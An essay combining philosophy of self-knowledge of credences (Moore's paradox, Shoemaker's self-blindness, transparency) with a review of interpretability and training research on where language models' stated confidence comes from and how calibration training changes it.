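Now suppose George has a credence of 0.7 that the morning ferry will run. The sentence corresponding to Moore's would be "It's 70% likely that the ferry will run, but I'm 95% confident that it will". Whether this sentence is defective depends on what "likely" means.

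If "70% likely" reports George's own confidence, the sentence contradicts itself, since it gives two different figures for the same thing. If it refers to an objective chance, the sentence may be fine. Someone who knows that a coin was biased 70% towards heads, and has heard from a reliable witness that it landed heads, can sensibly say that heads was 70% likely and that he is 95% confident of it. If "70% likely" means that the evidence supports the claim to that degree, George is admitting that he is more confident than he should be, which people sometimes do sincerely.

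The closest parallel to Moore's paradox comes from *credal expressivism*, which Dogramaci (2016), in *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief*, adopts from the philosophers Eric Swanson and Seth Yalcin. On this view, "The ferry will probably run" expresses a high credence that the ferry will run, rather than describing the speaker or an objective chance. "The ferry will run" expresses a belief in the same way. George would then express a credence of 0.7 in the first half of his sentence and report a credence of 0.95 in the second, so his assertion would undermine itself, as in Moore's case.

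A rational George will avoid the sentence on this reading, but that supports Shoemaker's argument less than it did before. George could also avoid it by saying "It's 95% likely, and I'm 95% confident", which is consistent even though both figures misstate his credence of 0.7. To rule this out, Shoemaker would need to show that George's credence leads him to say "70%" when someone asks how likely the ferry is to run. The corresponding step is easy to accept for plain belief, because someone who believes that it is raining and wants to be helpful will say "yes" when asked whether it is raining. Putting a degree of belief into a number takes a further skill, which George might lack even if his credence guides his choices.

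### Whether degrees of belief are transparent

In *Transparency and Partial Beliefs*, Tang asks whether the transparency method works for degrees of belief, so that a person could find out how confident she is that *p* by asking how likely it is that *p*. Tang requires "likely" to mean something objective, because otherwise the person would be reporting or expressing her confidence rather than consulting the world.

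Suppose first that "likely" refers to how often something happens. Ida is 80% confident that the universe began with the Big Bang, and knows that she is. But the universe began only once, so she has no useful frequency to consider.

Objective chance applies to single events, but someone can be 50% confident of something without believing that its chance is 0.5. Ida knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. She is 50% confident that it will land heads, although she knows that the chance of heads is either 0 or 1. In another of Tang's examples, Jack hears a claim from Sue, who he knows is right 60% of the time. He becomes 60% confident of it, but he shouldn't conclude that its chance is 0.6, because perhaps 60% of the things Sue says are certain to be true and the rest are certain to be false.

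The most promising candidate is *epistemic probability*, which is how strongly a person's total evidence supports a claim. It is 0.5 for Ida's coin and 0.6 for Sue's claim. But people forget their evidence, and Tang describes someone who became 80% confident of something she heard from a fairly reliable person and is still 70% confident long after forgetting why. If she considers the evidence she has now, she won't arrive at 70%.

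People can also be unsure what their evidence supports. Callum, a trainee doctor, cannot tell from the test results whether a tumour is benign. A senior colleague tells him how likely it is, but a loud noise keeps him from hearing whether she says "very likely" or "very unlikely". He now knows that the evidence strongly supports one answer, but not which, and he knows that his own confidence that the tumour is benign is still about 50%.

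The method could be changed so that Callum asks for his best *estimate* of the likelihood, but Tang would not count producing that estimate as consulting the world. If Callum thinks it equally probable that the figure is 0.95 or 0.05, his estimate is 0.5, which matches his confidence. But he gets that estimate by weighting each possibility by his confidence in it, which comes close to expressing his confidence.

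Dogramaci accepts the expressive route. On an extended version of credal expressivism, believing that there will probably be a war is the same as having a high credence that there will be one. A person can therefore consider the world, judge that there will probably be a war, and conclude that she has a high credence in it. Tang and Dogramaci disagree here mainly about what to call "transparency". The question for self-blindness is whether the person has a route to her credence that others lack. Dogramaci's method gives her one, provided that the likelihood she arrives at expresses the credence she has.

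### Whether anyone has special access to degrees

Dogramaci's main opponents doubt that such a route exists. According to him, Bayesian philosophers have traditionally held that we know our own degrees of belief the same way we know other people's. David Lewis, who gave the best-developed version of this view, held that ordinary people implicitly know the interpretivist theory of credence and apply it to themselves as they do to others, considering both the evidence a person has received and her behaviour.

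If that is our only access to our degrees of belief, everyone is self-blind about them, at least on Shoemaker's 1988 definition. Shoemaker treated the idea that we might all be self-blind as absurd, but a respectable theory implies it for degrees of belief.

Dogramaci argues that this theory cannot explain what we know about our own degrees of belief. Mathematical results called *representation theorems* derive a person's credences from her preferences, but they yield a unique answer only if we assume that her credences obey the laws of probability. Without that assumption, other sets of credences explain the same behaviour equally well. Lewis's theory places fewer demands on behaviour, so Dogramaci expects it to do no better. Yet people plainly know something about their degrees of belief, since they can say that they are nearly certain of one thing, doubtful of another and about fifty-fifty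 on a third.

This argument counts against Lewis's method as a source of precise knowledge, but it may not rule out rough inferences from behaviour. Dogramaci claims only that people have rough knowledge, and he accepts that hardly anyone can honestly give exact numbers outside a casino.

Ramsey had an older reason to doubt that we introspect degrees of belief. If a degree of belief were the intensity of a feeling, the strongest beliefs should come with the strongest feelings, but we feel almost nothing about things we take for granted. Dogramaci agrees, and looks for ways we might introspect degrees without detecting feelings. An inner scanner might register degrees directly. On a constitutive view, having a credence of 0.7 might partly consist in being disposed to be aware of it. Peter Carruthers holds that we learn our attitudes by interpreting evidence such as inner speech. If so, silently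 saying "there will probably be delays" could be evidence of a high credence.

The scanner view and the constitutive view might each give a person access to the *order* of her credences without the numbers. She would know that she is more confident of *p* than of *q*, but not by how much. To argue that people have access to more than the order, Dogramaci again relies on what they can express. For example, someone who thinks a die is twice as likely to land on any of its six faces as on an even number has a view about proportions as well as order.

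### Doubts about one's own credence

Parent (2025), in *Knowledge of One's Own Credences*, takes up a problem from Hume about people who are unsure of their credences. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.95 in *p* but is only 90% sure that this is her credence, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is really 0.7. If she averages over the two possibilities, she gets 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.925. Her doubt about herself has made her less confident of *p*. She may then doubt her second-order credence as well, and so on, and each doubt can wear away a little more. (In this example the loss occurs because the alternative is lower. If she thought a higher figure equally possible, the average could stay the same.)

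The problem disappears if she can be certain of her credence, and Parent describes circumstances in which she has reason to be. It is a psychological law that a person who says "The probability of *p* is *n*" as a reflex is expressing her own judgement. Parent then appeals to Lewis's *Principal Principle*, which requires a rational person's credence to match what she takes the objective chance to be. So if she is rational, her credence is *n*, and hearing herself say the sentence gives her a reason to be certain that it is *n*.

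The weak point is the assumption that she is rational. Someone whose judgement and credence do not match would hear herself make the same kind of statement and become equally certain, and she could not tell from the statement that anything was wrong.

Goodman raises a different difficulty in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities*. The question "How confident are you?" may not be about credence. Suppose Petra, Quinn and Rita are about to race and a coach thinks that Petra will win. We can ask how likely he thinks it is that Quinn will win, but it sounds odd to ask how confident he is that she will, because he doesn't think she will. Goodman concludes that people have degrees of confidence only in things they think are true, though they have subjective probabilities for much else.

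In another example, Juan thinks it 90% likely that he weighs at least 75 kg and 90% likely that he weighs at most 77 kg. He must then think it 80% likely that he weighs between 75 and 77 kg. If being confident of a claim meant giving it a probability above, say, 85%, Juan would be confident of each claim but not of both together. But that description of him sounds contradictory.

If Goodman is right, some apparent misreports of credence may be accurate reports of something else. But his account limits this possibility, because when someone answers a question, even with a guess, listeners do not distinguish how confident she is in the answer from how likely she thinks it is to be true. An interviewer can also avoid the problem by asking her how likely she thinks it is.

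### A person who bets at 0.7 and says 95%

A woman might be willing to pay at most 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the morning ferry runs, yet sincerely say that the ferry is 95% likely to run. Her bets suggest a credence of 0.7, but we would need to rule out other explanations before calling her self-blind.

She may have a credence of 0.95 and dislike risk. One can check this by offering her a ticket that pays a dollar if the ferry does *not* run. A cautious person with a credence of 0.95 would pay less than 5 cents for it. If she will pay up to 30 cents, caution does not explain her bets.

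She may also use "95%" loosely to mean "pretty sure", in which case she has misdescribed her credence because of how she uses percentages. One can test for this by asking her whether she is more confident that the ferry will run or that a ball drawn at random from an urn with 80 red balls out of 100 will be red. If she says the ferry, she does mean that she is more than 80% confident.

Another possibility is that her credence has lagged behind her judgement. Parrott describes a resident of a neighbourhood that has gradually become safe. If asked whether it is unsafe, he says no, but he still glances over his shoulder and fits extra locks, because his old belief has survived the change in his judgement. The bettor may likewise have looked at the latest timetable and judged the ferry 95% likely to run, while an older credence of 0.7 still guides her bets. If so, she can use the transparency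 method to learn what she now judges, but not the credence she acts on.

Shoemaker might say that she has both credences, just as he says that people who seem to have false beliefs about their beliefs really have contradictory beliefs. This would protect the constitutive view, since her report would match one of her credences. But it would also make her less rational, because no coherent set of credences assigns both 0.7 and 0.95 to the same proposition.

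If none of these explanations applies, her partial self-blindness could take three forms.

She might know which things she is surer of, but not how sure she is. Suppose her reports are too high but correctly ordered, so that she says 99% where her bets fit 0.9, 95% where they fit 0.7 and 80% where they fit 0.5. She can use the order to find the numbers, so this fault is milder than it seems. If she knows that she is less confident of the ferry than of drawing a red ball from the urn, and her confidence in the draw matches the 80% of balls that are red, she can tell that her credence in the ferry is below 0.8. She could narrow it further by imagining other urns. She wouldn't need to watch her own behaviour to do this, so she would still have first-person access to the number. She is really blind to it only if her knowledge of the order also fails when she compares the ferry with the urns.

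**Blindness on some subjects but not others.** The bettor may accurately report her credences about horses and the weather but not about ferries, perhaps because her brother runs the ferry company. This is the most plausible form of blindness. Tang cites Richard Moran's example of a therapy patient who has repressed her belief that a friend betrayed her and discovers that she holds it only by interpreting evidence. Shoemaker never denied that such cases occur. Parrott would not call the bettor self-blind, because she lacks first-person access only to certain beliefs.

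**Blindness to degree but not to belief.** A person may know what she believes on every subject but have no first-person access to how strongly she believes it. If she is asked whether the ferry will run, she says yes, and if she is then asked whether she believes it will, she says yes again. Everything in the argument about George applies to her belief. This form of self-blindness comes closest to Shoemaker's definition, which allows a creature to be self-blind about one kind of mental fact.

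His argument is also least able to exclude this form. The case against George depended on the claim that nothing in his behaviour would reveal his self-blindness, but the bettor's behaviour does reveal hers, because her bets conflict with her reports. Her other choices would conflict with them too. Suppose that she will lose $100 if she travels to the harbour and the ferry isn't running, and that a $10 call would tell her in advance. At a credence of 0.7 that the ferry is running, the call is worth making, since it saves her an expected loss of $30. At 0.95 it would save only $5. She makes the call, but if a friend asks why, she cites a 5% risk, which doesn't justify the cost. Siewert expected this kind of failure from people who lack self-knowledge.

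Shoemaker could reply that she falls short of normal rationality or conceptual capacity and so does not meet his definition. A person with a credence of 0.7 who understands percentages and wants to tell the truth should say "70%", just as George says "yes" when he believes that it is raining. The strength of this reply depends on what normal rationality requires. As Dogramaci notes, nobody's credences fully obey the laws of probability, so normal rationality has to allow for some incoherence, but it may not allow for a mismatch this large that she never corrects.

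The best test is therefore how she would correct her stated confidence. If she thinks again about the ferry, or imagines choosing between the ticket and the urn, and revises her answer to about 70%, she had first-person access all along but had used it carelessly. If such reflection always brings her back to 95%, and she changes her answer only after reading a record of her own bets, she has learned her credence from evidence that anyone else could use.

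## Where the stated number comes from inside the model

Researchers can record and alter every step by which a language model arrives at a stated confidence, but they can't watch a person turn a credence into a spoken number. The model's number could come from at least three places.

A model's stated confidence could be a reading of its output probability. Decision neuroscientists call this a *first-order* account of confidence, in which the signals that produce a choice also determine the confidence in it. If this is true of a model, its stated confidence should closely follow the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and altering the internal state that produces the answer should also change the stated confidence. A purely first-order system also cannot detect its own errors, because the signals that led it to a wrong answer also make it confident in that answer.

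On a *second-order* account, the model evaluates the answer separately, using information that is partly independent of what produced it. The model could then give an answer and also rate it as probably wrong. Its stated confidence should depend on an internal state that forms after it gives the answer and contains information missing from the token probabilities.

The model could also be imitating how people state their confidence. If people mostly choose high, round numbers when they write down how sure they are, a model trained on their text will tend to do the same. Its stated confidence should then vary with the form of the question and hardly at all with the answer.

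Some evidence suggests that stated confidence is partly a habit learned from training text. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traces stated confidence back to the training examples that influenced it, and compares examples about the subject of the question with examples that merely express confidence. The models did not base their confidence entirely on examples about the subject, and larger models relied on those examples no more than smaller ones did. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, also describes stated confidence as mimicry, citing experiments in which expressions of high certainty in a prompt made models less accurate. Some imitation is compatible with real self-evaluation, though, because a model that evaluates itself would still have to learn the words for its confidence from examples.

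### How Gemma 3 arrives at a rating

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for the source of stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B, a tuned model made by Google DeepMind, where they work. Gemma first answered trivia questions, 77.4% of them correctly. It then received a new prompt containing a question, its own answer, a line break, and instructions to rate the answer on the same ten-level scale as in the abstention experiments. The prompt ended with a colon, after which Gemma gave its rating. The ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so they carried some information about correctness.

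Gemma has 62 layers, and in each layer it represents every token by a long list of numbers called its activations. A mechanism called *attention* lets these activations take in information from earlier tokens but never from later ones. At the line break, the network has therefore processed the answer but not the instructions to rate it. If the activations there already determine the rating, Gemma computed it without using those instructions.

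The researchers first tested this by steering Gemma's activations, as in the abstention experiments. They derived the steering direction from 25 correct answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". Adding the direction at the line break raised the rating Gemma then gave, and subtracting it lowered that rating. Both effects were strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, but in later layers, 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token just after the line break.

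In the *patching* experiment, the researchers hid the answer from the network by replacing the answer's tokens with averages over other questions, and the confidence rating fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations at one token in one layer. Restoring the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. A full recovery was unlikely because the answer stayed hidden from the rest of the network.

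To test whether Gemma's activations at the line break represent confidence in the answer or the answer's content, the researchers swapped them between questions. When a question with a high confidence rating received the activations from one with a low rating, its rating fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised the rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings caused less change, so swapping the activations transfers confidence between questions.

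*Attention blocking* prevents one token from drawing on another. The researchers mainly used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9 almost immediately after the answer. Preventing the final colon from drawing on the line break changed the digit in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control token. Blocking the colon from the question and answer had no more effect than the control. Blocking the line break from the answer changed about 20% of the digits, with the effect occurring in earlier layers. Information about confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and then to the colon when the model gives its rating.

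With the longer prompt, blocking the colon from drawing on the line break had no effect, probably because the more than a hundred instruction tokens between them offer other routes. When no later token could draw on the answer, the first word of the rating changed in 70% of cases. When only the line break could draw on the answer, the word still changed in 40% of cases. The instruction tokens therefore also seem to draw on the answer directly, and some of the evaluation could happen there, after the request. Kumaran and colleagues accept that retrieval from the line break is the main route but not the only one.

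They also conclude that the evaluation is automatic, which is harder to establish. The rating prompt begins by announcing a question and the model's earlier answer, which might be enough to trigger an evaluation. Gemma also received the answer as text in a prompt. Its activations would match those from when it was answering only if all the preceding text were the same, but the original prompt began with the confidence instructions.

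The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, replacing the activations at the line break with an average made no difference, apparently because the end of its written reasoning held the same information.

### How much the rating owes to output probability

Gemma produces the first token of its answer at the colon just before the answer. On a first-order account, changing the activations there should change the confidence rating. Kumaran and colleagues tried steering them, patching them and replacing them with averages, and none of these had any effect. A linear prediction from the activations at the colon captured about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break. This is good evidence against the idea that the rating is simply read from the first token's probability.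 It is weaker evidence about longer answers, because their later tokens get their probabilities at other points.

In a second test, the researchers summarised each answer's output probabilities with six numbers: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of its tokens' log probabilities, and the log probabilities of its first and last tokens. Together these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The 75% figure comes from a separate analysis that tuned its prediction method, so it isn't directly comparable with these results. Random variation in the ratings can't be the main reason the 10% figure is so low, because ratings of the same answers under two different prompts explained 40% of each other's variance.

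Stated confidence in Gemma is therefore not mainly a reading of the answer's token probabilities. However, all six measures describe only the answer's exact wording, and the model might have given the same answer in other words. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues implies that a calibrated base model can estimate how likely it is to give an answer, whatever the wording. Some of the extra 38% could reflect such an estimate, which would make stated confidence closer to an output probability than these figures suggest.

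Kumaran and colleagues call the state at the line break a richer evaluation of the answer. It may be richer, but the ratings based on it separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the average log-probability of the tokens did (AUROC 0.71 compared with 0.75). The second-order state could even be an evaluation of something other than truth, such as the readiness to commit that Kumaran found in stated confidence.

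### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A network may also contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* asked Qwen-2.5-7B-Base each question 50 times and recorded how often the model was right. The paper then fitted a linear probe to predict this accuracy from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had answered. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only to rate its chance of solving a problem, not to solve it.

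On new questions, the accuracy probe captured up to 55% of the variance and the confidence probe up to 85%. Yet their directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer.

Two probes can point in perpendicular directions and still give identical readings, for example when each uses a different one of two activations that always rise and fall together. The researchers therefore looked for ten directions for each quantity instead of one. After they removed all ten accuracy directions, the prediction of stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its success. The strongest correlation they found between the two sets was 0.40, so the separation is substantial but not complete.

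Qwen-2.5-7B-Base is a pretrained model, so preference tuning cannot be the whole cause of this separation. The direction for stated confidence also partly persists after tuning. Steering the tuned Llama-3.1-8B with a direction taken from its base version moved its average stated confidence from 87.8% to as low as 11.4% and as high as 95.8%.

The accuracy direction differs from output probability. It predicts how often the model is right, whereas the models' output probabilities on the same mathematics problems were very badly calibrated, with an ECE of 68 to 75 percentage points. The stated confidences were much better calibrated, with an ECE of 15 to 36 points. A stated confidence could therefore follow the output probability without depending on the accuracy direction, or the reverse.

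The relation between the directions also depends on what the prompt asks for. For this comparison, the researchers used a different method, computing each direction as the difference between average activations for high and low values of the quantity. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the cosine similarity between the two directions rose to 0.26 in layer 21. When it asked for a rating and a solution together, the similarity was negative in every layer and reached −0.63 in layer 15, so the direction for higher stated confidence pointed partly towards lower accuracy.

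The researchers call this "reasoning contamination", but the name is doubtful because their combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal must come from the request to solve the problem or from the model's preparation to solve it.

These results are compatible with the findings on Gemma. Qwen rated its chances of answering correctly before it had an answer, so it could evaluate only the question, while Gemma rated an answer already in its context.

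Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured stated confidence before and after models answered and found that it was usually more informative afterwards. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79 on mathematics, although with wide margins of error, and fell from 0.77 to 0.70 on logic. In five open models with about 7 to 32 billion parameters, it rose by 0.02 to 0.08 in every subject. A model that evaluated its answer would show this improvement, unlike one that stated its confidence out of habit.

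Even after the models had answered, probes on the open models' activations did better than the models' stated confidence. The table shows the average change when Kale replaced stated confidence with the best probe.

| Subject | Change in ECE | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | −0.17 | +0.10 |
| Logic | −0.18 | +0.15 |
| Mathematics | −0.06 | +0.07 |

The comparison favours the probes, because each was trained on about 1,000 questions marked right or wrong. Rescaling the reports using the same questions would also have lowered their ECE, but would not have raised their AUROC. The gains in AUROC are therefore better evidence than the gains in ECE that the activations contain information missing from the reports.

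### Why the number stays high

Many models state nearly the same high confidence every time, which is puzzling if they really evaluate their answers. The small tuned models in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* did this, although the spread of their output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better than their stated confidence did.

Part of the explanation is that the models and prompts differ. Gemma 3 27B used both ends of its scale. But Magistral chose "Almost certain" about 92% of the time, and swapping its activations at the line break still shifted its ratings, especially by raising low ones. So an internal evaluation can affect a model's ratings even when those ratings seldom vary.

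This can happen if something later in the computation pushes the number up. Suppose a model can say only "95%" or "70%", and the logarithm of the odds that it says "95%" is *b* + *s*, where *s* is its evaluation of the answer, from −1 for a doubtful one to +1 for a good one, and *b* is a constant push towards the higher number. If *b* is 0, the probability of "95%" ranges from 0.27 to 0.73, and a model that always gives its most probable reply will say "70%" for doubtful answers and "95%" for good ones. If *b* is 3, the probability ranges from 0.88 to 0.98, and the model says "95%" every time. The evaluation is the same in both cases, but in the second it no longer affects which number the model says.

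Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, found components that may supply such a push in two tuned models with 3 billion parameters. In some cases, a model's confidence was much higher for its own wrong answer than for the correct answer the researchers put in its place. They traced the difference to a small set of components that act at the last token before the confidence number, mostly in the middle and later layers. Adjusting ten of these components reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-3B from 0.492 to 0.111, and that of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.570 to 0.018.

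Another adjustment gave Llama more useful reports, with a Brier score of 0.146 instead of 0.161, although its ECE of 0.063 was not the lowest. Given how Zhao and colleagues chose their cases, the components may favour the model's own answers rather than high numbers in general. A second-order evaluation can have this bias. Kumaran and colleagues mention that people often become more confident in an option after choosing it.

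The form of the question also has a large effect on the confidence a model states. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories such as one about a pencil hidden in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil must be in the blue box, but if it rules out only white, the pencil could be in either the red or the blue one. When a story left the answer open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5.

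The test's design partly explains the last figure. Any score below 5 counted as uncertain, and the model gave its score without answering first, so a 5 could mean it was certain the question had no definite answer. Even so, the difference between words and abstention is hard to explain if a single evaluation determines every kind of report.

The researchers then examined how the model produces words such as "might". They used a *transcoder*, a tool that re-describes a layer's computation as many simpler features, and identified 20 features that push the model towards uncertain words. Switching these off in stories where the model had correctly expressed uncertainty made it express certainty every time. Switching off the 20 leading features for certainty had no effect. This model appears to express certainty by default, unless a small group of features overrides it.

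Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 errors in words and 30 of 82 errors in abstention, but only 1 of 241 errors in the numerical score. The model already gave a score of 5 an average probability of 0.95 in those cases, so strengthening the features rarely changed its reply, much as in the example with *b* = 3. But Mazzaccara and colleagues had selected the features for their effect on words like "might" and "could", so another possible explanation is that numbers depend on other features.

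A model's self-evaluation can thus have some effect on the number it states, while a habit of expressing certainty, which may come from human text, keeps most of the numbers high. The evidence comes from several models, however, and no experiment has traced both effects in a single model.

### What a probe can show

A probe can find information that the network does not use. In Gemma, probes could decode stated confidence from the token just after the line break, but steering and patching at that token had no effect on the rating. If the researchers had relied on probes alone, they might have concluded that this token helped produce the rating.

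A probe can also create a connection that the network lacks. If a model's activations represent a question's topic and the number of steps it requires, a probe trained on right and wrong answers can learn that the model usually gets long algebra problems wrong, even though the model may have no state that represents "I will probably get this wrong". Kale found that predictors trained with the help of the probes gave inconsistent results when moved between subjects, for example from factual recall to mathematics, as one would expect if they had learned the signs of difficulty in each subject rather than a general signal of confidence.

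*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* claims that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong and fails to read the information out. In support, its researchers used the accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer the stated confidence on each question, which reduced Qwen's ECE from 36.0 to 10.7 percentage points. But it was the researchers who connected the two. They had trained the probe on the model's record of right and wrong answers, and the steering carried its reading to the report. Their success shows that the activations contain enough information to correct the report, but the model may have no way of its own to use it. (Retraining might give it one, but this would not show that it had one before.)

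Steering provides evidence about causes, but it also has limits. The researchers built their direction for stated confidence from prompts with instructions about how confident to be, including an instruction to stay below 20 on most problems, so the direction may partly represent obedience to such instructions. They steered only along this direction and did not test whether the accuracy direction influences anything the model does.

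A better test would change the accuracy direction and measure both the model's choices and its stated confidence. If the model then declined to answer different questions, as it did under steering in the abstention experiments, but stated the same confidence, its choices would depend on information that its stated confidence does not reflect.

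## Whether reports can be made to follow the model's own probabilities

A woman who bets as if her confidence were 0.7 but says "95%" may never have learned to use percentages. If practice with urns of coloured balls brought her reports into line with her bets, we would conclude that she already had access to her credence and had only lacked a way to express it. Researchers can try something similar with language models by training them to state their confidence differently. If a little training makes a model's reports match its credences, the model may already have had access to them. But training can also create new abilities, so the match alone does not show that the model had this access before training.

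The interpretation also depends on what the training rewards. Most methods try to make reports calibrated by rewarding stated confidence that matches whether the answer is correct. A few reward stated confidence that matches the model's internal confidence, so that the reports are faithful. Researchers usually estimate this internal confidence from how often the model's sampled answers agree.

### Rewarding reports that match correctness

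Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapt the Brier score to stated confidence. The model answers a question and then gives its confidence as a whole percentage. Just before it does so, it assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100. If *q*ᵢ is the probability of the number *i*, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

$$\ell(q, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

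Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question. If it always states the same confidence *c*, its average loss is the ordinary Brier score, 0.21 + (*c* − 0.7)², which is about 0.27 for "95%" and 0.21 for "70%". The model therefore does best by putting all its probability on "70%". If it instead says "100%" seven times in ten and "0%" otherwise, its average report is still 70%, but its average loss is 0.42.

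Li and colleagues trained three tuned models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning, and tested them on new HotpotQA questions and four other tests. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence.

| Model | HotpotQA: before | HotpotQA: after | Other four tests, average: before | Other four tests, average: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
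| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |

The benefit was much smaller for Qwen, and its error on grade-school mathematics fell only from 0.1306 to 0.1302. However, models trained on percentages also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones when they had to say "high", "medium" or "low", so the training did more than change how they used particular numbers.

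In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning instead. A stated confidence of *p* earns a reward of 2*p* − *p*² if the answer is right and −*p*² if it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 1.4*p* − *p*² on average, which is highest at *p* = 0.7. Training reduced the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. Wrong answers stated with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% of all errors to 3.9%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that always stated its average accuracy would score about 0.23, so the trained model must also state higher confidence, on average, when it is right than when it is wrong.

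The researchers then compared the model's internal workings before and after training. They used a *logit lens*, which converts each layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. Before training, the model ended up with most of its probability on high confidence numbers whether its answer was right or wrong. After training, much of that probability moved to low numbers when the answer was wrong. Training changed the model's predictions mainly at the confidence number and left the overall structure of its activations largely intact. When the researchers instead trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning, the later layers changed much more.

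Guo and colleagues conclude that training the model's stated confidence sharpened a confidence-related structure that the model already had. The limited internal change supports this, because it suggests that training mostly used information already in the activations. But that information might be about the question's topic and difficulty rather than a degree of belief in the answer. Guo and colleagues also argue that such a small update only reweights responses the model could already give. This rules out very little, since a language model gives some probability to almost any string of tokens.

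Rewarding correctness can also improve calibration without improving discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports an experiment in which a similar reward lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B but did not raise its AUROC. Before training, the model stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model outputs, so the frequency of the rare ones hardly changed. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

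To fix this, the researchers first train the model on examples that cover the range of confidence levels evenly. They report that this improved both calibration and discrimination under five reinforcement learning methods. The result fits the idea that models lack a way to express their confidence, because a model that never outputs "40%" cannot be rewarded for doing so. But the confidence levels in the examples depend on which answers were right, so the examples may also teach the model which questions are hard.

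### Rewarding reports that match internal confidence

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a confidence score for each sentence they write. The researchers estimated the model's internal confidence in a sentence by checking how consistent it was with other sampled responses. They rewarded scores close to this estimate, along with correct answers, factual calibration and the right format.

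They also asked the model to predict what share of its scores would be faithful, meaning within a set distance of its internal confidence. If *F* is the true share and *F̂* the model's prediction, the quality of the prediction is

$$Z = 1 - (\hat{F} - F)^2.$$

Training compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that earn more than the average reward. When a response's reward for faithfulness is above average, the method multiplies the excess by 1 + *Z*. Suppose three of a response's four scores are faithful, so that *F* is 0.75. If the model predicts 0.95, *Z* is 0.96 and the factor is 1.96. If it predicts 0.25, *Z* is 0.75 and the factor is 1.75. Training therefore most strongly reinforces responses whose scores are faithful and whose faithfulness the model predicts well.

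Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3 some training on the output format, then applied this method using 2,000 questions from PopQA, a trivia test. They tested the models on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. On a faithfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to make them more faithful. Without the multiplier, Llama reached 0.77, while Qwen3-8B fell slightly to 0.51.

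The multiplier's advantage may not come entirely from self-prediction, because the multiplier always lies between 1 and 2 and so also gives faithfulness more weight than ordinary training does. But the trained models did about as well on mathematics as on trivia, and training on mathematics problems instead of trivia still gave average scores of 0.80 and 0.81. The models had therefore learned more than which trivia questions they answer consistently.

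The attempt to train Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* was less successful at first. The researcher had preregistered the method and a rule for judging its success. Gemma answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence it should state, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The researcher planned to train it only on questions where its most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers.

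That left 1,107 questions, most with a target of 95%, so Gemma could do well in training by always saying "95%". On 1,000 new questions, it stated near-maximum confidence 98.4% of the time, and the AUROC of its reports fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Its accuracy also fell, from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the registered rule for this outcome was to stop.

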